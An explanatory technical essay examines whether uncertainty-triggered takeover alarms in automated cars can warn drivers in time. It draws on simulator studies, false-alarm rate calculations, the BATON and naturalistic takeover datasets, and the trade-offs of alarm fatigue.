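An uncertainty alarm doesn't go off if every sampled network makes the same mistake, so the person has to notice the problem without help. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this in *From Awareness to Intent*. They put 48 experienced drivers in a moving simulator and showed them automated drives through a town, each with six failures and no takeover request. In half the failures the hazard was in plain view, such as a construction zone, and in the other half it was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car that was itself visible well beforehand.

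Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures analysed (85%), on average 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. They had about 1.1 seconds more when the hazard was visible than when it was hidden, and about 0.6 seconds less in darkness.

The 85% probably overstates how many crashes the drivers would have avoided. A takeover counted as successful as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than 10° or pressed the brake more than 10% of the way, and the simulator then paused. At 30 mph a driver has to brake hard for a full second to stop in time, so an average of 1.1 seconds leaves almost no margin, and drivers who acted later than average could still have hit the pedestrian. The drivers had also practised on one failure before meeting six more, so they had good reason to be alert. A commuter whose car has driven well for months would probably do worse. Wang, He and colleagues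 cite earlier experiments in which people busy with another task responded more slowly to silent lane-keeping failures and strayed further out of their lane.

Each driver saw one of four displays projected onto the road ahead. One was blank, one showed boxes around the objects the car had detected, one showed the car's planned path, and one showed both the boxes and the path. During a failure, a pedestrian might have no box, or the planned path might run through them. An attentive driver could therefore see the car's mistake, even though the car gave no alarm.

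The displays had no significant direct effect on whether people took over. Drivers who saw the boxes rated their own awareness 0.6 points higher than drivers with no display (the average rating was 5.2), and drivers with higher ratings took over more often. The researchers infer from this that displays help by improving awareness. However, drivers gave the ratings after each event, when they already knew whether they had reacted, so a successful takeover may have raised the rating, rather than greater awareness leading to the takeover. The experiment could also easily have missed a real benefit, because only 12 people saw each display and the researchers calculated that it had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

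The effect on trust is more worrying, because these drivers were watching a car that failed six times. Showing the planned path raised trust in the car by 16 points, and showing both the path and the boxes raised it by 21. The average trust score across all drivers was 46. Adding the path to the boxes also lowered drivers' awareness ratings, perhaps because there was too much to look at.

### Could a graded display prepare the driver?

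To make up for short warnings, supporters of uncertainty triggers suggest that the car could show its uncertainty all the time, or give a mild alert when it starts to rise. They hope the driver would then have looked up and begun to understand the scene by the time the real alarm sounded. If this brought the takeover time down to the 1.14 seconds in the manufacturers' figures, a 3-second warning would be long enough at 30 mph.

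*Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025) describes an online simulation in which 60 people experienced takeover requests in varying traffic while occupied with different tasks. In some scenarios, an alert about the car's uncertainty came before the request. With the alert, participants rated themselves better prepared and rated the notice they received more highly. They also understood the reason for the request better and found it slightly easier to switch from their other task. Trust, fatigue and stress had less influence on the takeover when the alert was given.

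These results support the first half of the reply, that an early alert can make people feel ready, but they do not show that people avoided more crashes. As Feng points out, better ratings of takeover information do not necessarily mean better awareness of the situation. An online study also cannot test whether someone steers well in a moving car.

Even if people respond better, the uncertainty has to rise early enough for them to take over. A distracted driver needs perhaps 7 seconds to look up, understand the scene and act, so the first, mild alert should come about 7 seconds before the crash. If the uncertainty estimate rises only in the last 3 seconds, the alert will come too late, however good the display is. Lowering the threshold for the first alert would help, but it would also cause more false alarms.

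A graded display can also mislead the driver when the policy is confidently wrong. If the car misses a pedestrian and all its networks agree, the display shows low uncertainty, and a driver who has learned to rely on it may therefore keep reading instead of watching the road. Wang, He and colleagues measured an increase in trust that suggests this could happen, although none of their displays showed uncertainty. Unlike a low uncertainty reading, which conceals the error, boxes and a planned path at least give an attentive driver a chance to spot it.

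An uncertainty display seems most promising for a safety driver, who is already watching the road and could look more closely when uncertainty rises. Someone watching a film may not see the display, so the warning would have to be a sound or vibration, which would make it just an earlier alarm.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have given human drivers a driving policy's real uncertainty signal and measured whether they avoided a crash. The computer experiments tested alarms without drivers, while the takeover experiments tested drivers using alarms or failures that the researchers scheduled. Combining a warning time from the first kind of experiment with a takeover time from the second, as in the obstacle example, gives only a rough estimate because the two times may depend on each other. Scenes that confuse a policy may also confuse a driver, which would make takeovers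 slowest when uncertainty is high.

A simulator study could settle much of this. Researchers would first run a recent policy alone until it had failed many times, saving the state of the simulation about a minute before each failure. They would then start each participant from one of these saved states, with the policy driving and its uncertainty computed live. The alarm threshold would be fixed beforehand on other drives. Some participants would watch the road, and others would do a task that takes their eyes off it. The failures should include confident mistakes as often as the policy makes them, so that the alarm sometimes fails to sound.

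One group would drive without an alarm and another with the uncertainty alarm. A third would get equally frequent alarms at random times, to check whether any benefit comes from the uncertainty signal or just from startling people into looking up. For a fourth, the same signal would trigger automatic braking instead of a takeover request. If the fourth group had as few crashes as the second, there would be little reason to involve the driver in these emergencies.

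The simulation would have to continue after the driver first touched the wheel or brake, until the car had stopped or driven on safely. Researchers would count crashes, including new ones caused by the takeover, and record when the steering became stable. Participants should also drive without a failure until they stop expecting one. The experiment would need many participants, since each can provide only one or two natural responses. If each driver faced a single failure, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from 30% to 15% would require about 120 drivers in each group.

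## How many false alarms does a useful warning cost?

In the PilotNet comparison by Grewal and colleagues, ensembles did best at a threshold that should produce 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the car failed once in 100 hours, its driver would get about 360 false alarms for each failure.

### From a confidence level to alarms per hour

Grewal and colleagues set their thresholds by fitting a gamma distribution to the highest uncertainty score in each window of normal driving. The distribution has a shape κ and a scale θ, and the threshold τ is the score that a chosen share γ of normal windows should stay below:

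$$\int_0^{\tau}\frac{u^{\kappa-1}e^{-u/\theta}}{\Gamma(\kappa)\,\theta^{\kappa}}\,du=\gamma .$$

The share γ is called the confidence level. An hour contains 3,600 one-second windows, so the expected number of false alarms per hour is 3,600(1 − γ). In the last two columns of the table, the car is assumed to fail once in 100 hours and the alarm to catch 94% of failures.

| Confidence level | False alarms per hour | Average time between them | False alarms per failure | Share of alarms that are correct |
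|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 180 | 20 seconds | 18,000 | 0.005% |
| 0.99 | 36 | 100 seconds | 3,600 | 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 3.6 | 17 minutes | 360 | 0.26% |
| 0.9999 | 0.36 | 2.8 hours | 36 | 2.5% |
| 0.99999 | 0.036 | 28 hours | 3.6 | 21% |

Dropout did best at levels of 0.95 or 0.99 and got worse at higher ones, so an alarm based on it would sound at least about every 100 seconds if the car checked once a second. At the same rate of checking, the 2018 simulator alarm, which had a false positive rate of 28%, would go off about 1,000 times an hour.

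The failure rate in the table is invented. The 94% comes from the simulator, where the ensembles of 5 and 50 networks caught that share of failures at the 0.999 level. A higher threshold would probably catch fewer. The table also counts every window above the threshold as a separate alarm. If high scores came in runs of five, the driver would notice one long alarm every 83 minutes at the 0.999 level. That is easier to tolerate, but there would still be 72 false alarms for each failure.

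The least safe assumption is that everyday driving resembles the drive used to fit the curve. In the SelfOracle developers' worked example, the threshold is 0.056 at the 0.95 level, and the same curve gives 0.076 at 0.999 and 0.096 at 0.99999. The last threshold is less than twice the first but allows 5,000 times fewer false alarms, so a small change in the scores has a large effect on the false alarm rate. If duller light raised every score by 10%, the 0.999 threshold would produce about 15 false alarms an hour instead of 3.6.

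The highest levels also depend on a part of the curve with hardly any data. At a level of 0.99999, engineers would expect one false alarm in 28 hours of normal driving, but Grewal and colleagues had one sunny simulation for each of their three sets of drives.

### Why precision in a test says little about the road

If a share b of all windows comes just before a failure, and the alarm has recall R and false positive rate F, its precision is

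$$P=\frac{Rb}{Rb+F(1-b)} .$$

An alarm with a recall of 94% and a false positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of 99% in a test where one window in ten precedes a failure. On a road where the car fails once in 100 hours, only one in 360,000 one-second windows precedes a failure, and the alarm's precision drops to 0.26%.

The PilotNet tests were much closer to the first case, with 265 failures in 380,717 images. At 15 images a second, that would be about 7 hours of driving with a failure every minute and a half. The five-network ensemble's average precision of 78% in those tests is therefore almost no help in predicting how well it would perform on a commute.

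Public figures on how often real cars fail are poor. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) collected companies' own claims for 2018, which ranged from one disengagement per hour for comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, to one per 11,000 miles for Waymo. At an average of 30 mph, Waymo's figure is one disengagement every 367 hours, and the 0.999 level would give about 1,300 false alarms for each disengagement. According to the paper, there is no accepted standard for when a disengagement should occur. Many disengagements also prevent nothing worse than an awkward manoeuvre, so real failures are rarer than disengagements.

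A better policy increases the number of false alarms per failure. When engineers set the threshold from normal driving, they fix the number of false alarms per hour, regardless of how good the policy is. If they retrain the policy so that it fails a tenth as often and refit the threshold for the same hourly rate, the driver gets ten times as many false alarms per failure.

A car that fails once in 100 hours could give no more than one false alarm in about 106 hours if half of all its alarms are to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is that low would take about 320 hours of normal driving without a false alarm.

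### Predicting takeovers in everyday driving

Most takeover datasets cannot show how often false alarms would occur. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents 16,446 takeovers recorded on real roads as 20-second clips, and notes that counting false alarms per hour requires continuous recordings.

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in April 2026, supplies such recordings from the everyday drives of volunteers with a comma.ai device on the windshield. The part used for testing models has 162.1 hours of driving by 150 people, with 1,793 takeovers. The assistance was on for about 89 of those hours, so drivers switched it off about once every three minutes of use. In nearly all cases, openpilot had been steering while the car's own cruise control managed the speed.

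A model receives 5 seconds of data and predicts whether the driver will take over within the next 3 seconds. The benchmark has two versions of this task:

- Detection: the model can see the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel.
- Anticipation: the model cannot see these signals, and the data before a takeover end at least 1 second before the driver begins to act.

The table gives the share of takeovers that the best model caught when the researchers set the threshold to allow a given number of false alarms per hour.

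| False alarms per hour | Detection | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 1% |
| 1 | 28% | 2% |
| 2 | 32% | 2% |

At one false alarm an hour, the median earliest warning in the detection task was 3.0 seconds, the most the task allowed. Fewer than half of the warnings came a full 3 seconds ahead, so the median is probably rounded up. Three seconds would be long enough for an attentive driver at town speeds, but the model got most of its information from the driver. An alarm triggered by the driver touching the brake is no use as a takeover request, because the driver is already intervening.

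In the anticipation task, 2% means two takeovers out of 92. This task leaves out 125 of the detection task's 217 takeovers because the driver had begun to act too early to leave usable data. So in more than half of the takeovers, the driver was already pressing a pedal or moving the wheel about 2 seconds before the assistance switched off.

Precision also depends heavily on how often the event occurs. In the detection task, the model caught 61 takeovers in about 16 hours and gave 16 false alarms, so 79% of its alarms were correct. If the event happened once in 100 hours, a model with the same recall and the same hourly rate of false alarms would be correct in only 0.3% of its alarms.

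Wang, Li and colleagues tested many model variants to try to anticipate takeovers better. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing would score 0.035. Their standard model reached 0.056, and the best variant reached 0.070. Giving the models a full minute of data, or video of both the road and the driver, did not raise the scores further. They conclude that the recorded signals contain little information about a coming takeover, and suggest measuring the driver's gaze or physiology instead.

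BATON includes one attempt that resembles an input monitor. The researchers trained a model to predict the video a few moments ahead and used its uncertainty and prediction errors as extra inputs. This lowered the anticipation score slightly, to 0.049 at best. None of the inputs measured the uncertainty of the policy that was steering, so BATON has not tested the kind of alarm that Michelmore and colleagues proposed.

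### openpilot's own predictor

openpilot's driving model is an end-to-end policy that also estimates the probability that its driver will disengage it, at five horizons. This is a learned failure predictor, not a Bayesian uncertainty estimate. A single network has learned from past drives when people tend to switch the system off.

*LaND* (2020) describes how to train a predictor of this kind for a robot. The network receives the current observation and a series of planned actions, and outputs a probability of disengagement for each step. Disengagements are rare in the recordings, so each training batch is balanced so that half of its sequences end in one. This helps the network learn, but it inflates the probabilities. Suppose one sequence in 1,000 actually ends in a disengagement. A network trained on an even mixture might output 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, but the true odds are about 999 times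 lower, which gives a probability of 0.9%. Taking the 90% literally would cause many false alarms. comma.ai may train its predictor differently.

Wang, Li and colleagues recovered openpilot's predictions from the original logs and scored them on the detection task. The predictions scored 0.293 and a simple model based on the car's signals scored 0.771, while guessing would score 0.122. When each takeover counted only once, however many windows preceded it, the first two scores fell to 0.101 and 0.732.

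The logs were available for only 26 drives, and the five in the test set contained 30 takeovers. The simple model also received the driver's pedal and steering inputs, while openpilot's driving model works mainly from images of the road. The anticipation task would allow a fairer comparison, but the five drives contained only three suitable takeovers. The researchers' conclusion that a production system's predictor leaves most of the task unsolved is true of the detection task, but an alarm for the driver does not need to detect what the driver is already doing.

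### Why drivers take over

For all these scores, the event to predict is a takeover, but most takeovers have little to do with danger. Wang and Zhou classified their takeovers by what the car did next.

| Situation | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in the lane or following another car | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping at a red light or stop sign | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 16% |
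| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

In 60% of takeovers, the driver turned, stopped at a signal or changed lanes, and most of these takeovers were probably planned. If BATON has a similar mix, an alarm that perfectly predicted dangerous situations would still miss more than half of the takeovers in BATON. Conversely, a dangerous moment the driver didn't notice counts as safe driving, so an alarm there counts as false.

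Wang and Zhou screened 5,781 takeovers at speeds above about 11 km/h for signs of danger, such as hard braking or less than 2 seconds to a collision. They reviewed 749 that they call safety-critical. In 43% of these the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, in 16% it was in a sharp bend, and in 11% another vehicle had cut in. The 749 are 13% of the takeovers screened, but this is not an estimate of how many takeovers were necessary, because four of the nine criteria select the most extreme 2% of cases.

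Takeovers are somewhat easier to predict within a single type of situation. When a car was closing on the vehicle ahead, drivers were more likely to take over if it was closing faster than a model of human braking would have allowed. A predictor that used this and other measures of the approach had an AUC of 0.765, but it predicted takeovers only a quarter of a second ahead, which is too late for a useful warning.

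Drivers also take over for reasons that no sensor on the car would reveal. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Some switched the system off because they enjoyed driving or were in a hurry, others because a passenger was uncomfortable or the car's behaviour embarrassed them in front of other road users. They also took over when they expected the car to fail, often before it had done anything wrong.

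A predictor trained on all these takeovers learns when people prefer to drive, which could help make the transfer of control smooth. But a safety alarm needs labels that separate danger from preference. The 2-second collision criterion partly separates the two, but it depends on what happened after the driver took over, and nobody knows what the car would have done otherwise.

### What drivers do after repeated false alarms

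With a threshold of 0.999, someone who drives for an hour a day would get three or four false alarms on most days and one real warning in about three months. By then they would have learned that the alarm is almost always false.

There is little direct evidence of what such a driver would do. Nordhoff and De Winter cite earlier research listing false alarms and low perceived reliability among the reasons people stop using automation that could help them. In their own interviews, drivers described "phantom braking", in which the car brakes hard for no visible reason. The researchers link it to people temporarily giving up the system. Drivers also complained that the system disengaged for supposed inattention when they were watching the road.

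These accounts come from volunteers recruited through online Tesla communities, and 91% of them were men. People who had given up on the system were probably less likely to take part. The interviews also concern unwanted braking and disengagement, which are more disruptive than a sound. They suggest that false alarms can drive people away from a system, but they cannot measure how much a driver's response slows as false alarms accumulate. There appear to be no controlled experiments on this with a driving policy's uncertainty alarm.

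An alarm has a recall of zero once drivers switch it off. An alarm that they leave on but learn to distrust could be worse than none if they still rely on it to sound when something is seriously wrong.

### Can an alarm be cheap enough?

One argument for a low threshold is that false alarms are worth tolerating to prevent a crash. Under the earlier rule for handing over, this argument holds when pqL > c, where p is the probability that a failure is coming when the alarm sounds, q is the probability that the response prevents it, L is the loss from the failure, and c is the loss from the alarm.

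Suppose a failure is 1,000 times as bad as a takeover request, and the car fails once in 100 hours. At the 0.999 level, p, the share of requests that precede a failure, is 0.26%, so requests are worthwhile if people respond well enough at least 38% of the time. The false alarms could push the response rate below that. At the 0.99 level, requests are not worthwhile even if everyone always responds well enough.

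A less disruptive alarm meets the condition more easily. If slowing down slightly is a tenth as disruptive as a takeover request and prevents failures as reliably, it is worthwhile at the 0.99 level on the same terms. This favours graded warnings like those of Michelmore and colleagues, which slow the car before they involve the driver.

Slowing down does little harm only if it is gentle and infrequent. If each slowdown lasts 5 seconds, the car spends a quarter of its time slowing down at the 0.95 level, but only 18 seconds an hour at 0.999. Phantom braking may also increase rear-end collisions, as Nordhoff and De Winter note. Assuming the same harms as before, braking at the 0.999 level does more harm than good if more than about one braking in 600 causes an equally serious collision, even if braking prevents every failure detected in advance.

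A quiet display avoids these risks. comma.ai's latest device, for example, shows openpilot's confidence as a ball that rises and turns green. Such a display doesn't interrupt the driver, but each glance takes attention from the road, and q is low if the driver seldom looks.

Engineers can also reduce false alarms by requiring the uncertainty to stay high. If successive windows were independent, sounding the alarm only after three in a row exceeded the 0.95 threshold would cut false alarms from 180 an hour to about 0.45. Successive camera images are similar, so the real reduction would be much smaller. The rule also delays the alarm by 2 seconds, leaving only 1 second of a 3-second warning.

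Sending the alarm to a remote assistant spares the driver, but the assistant then has to handle the false alarms. Waymo has one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars. If all the cars were driving and each sent 3.6 needless requests an hour, each assistant would receive one about every 23 seconds.
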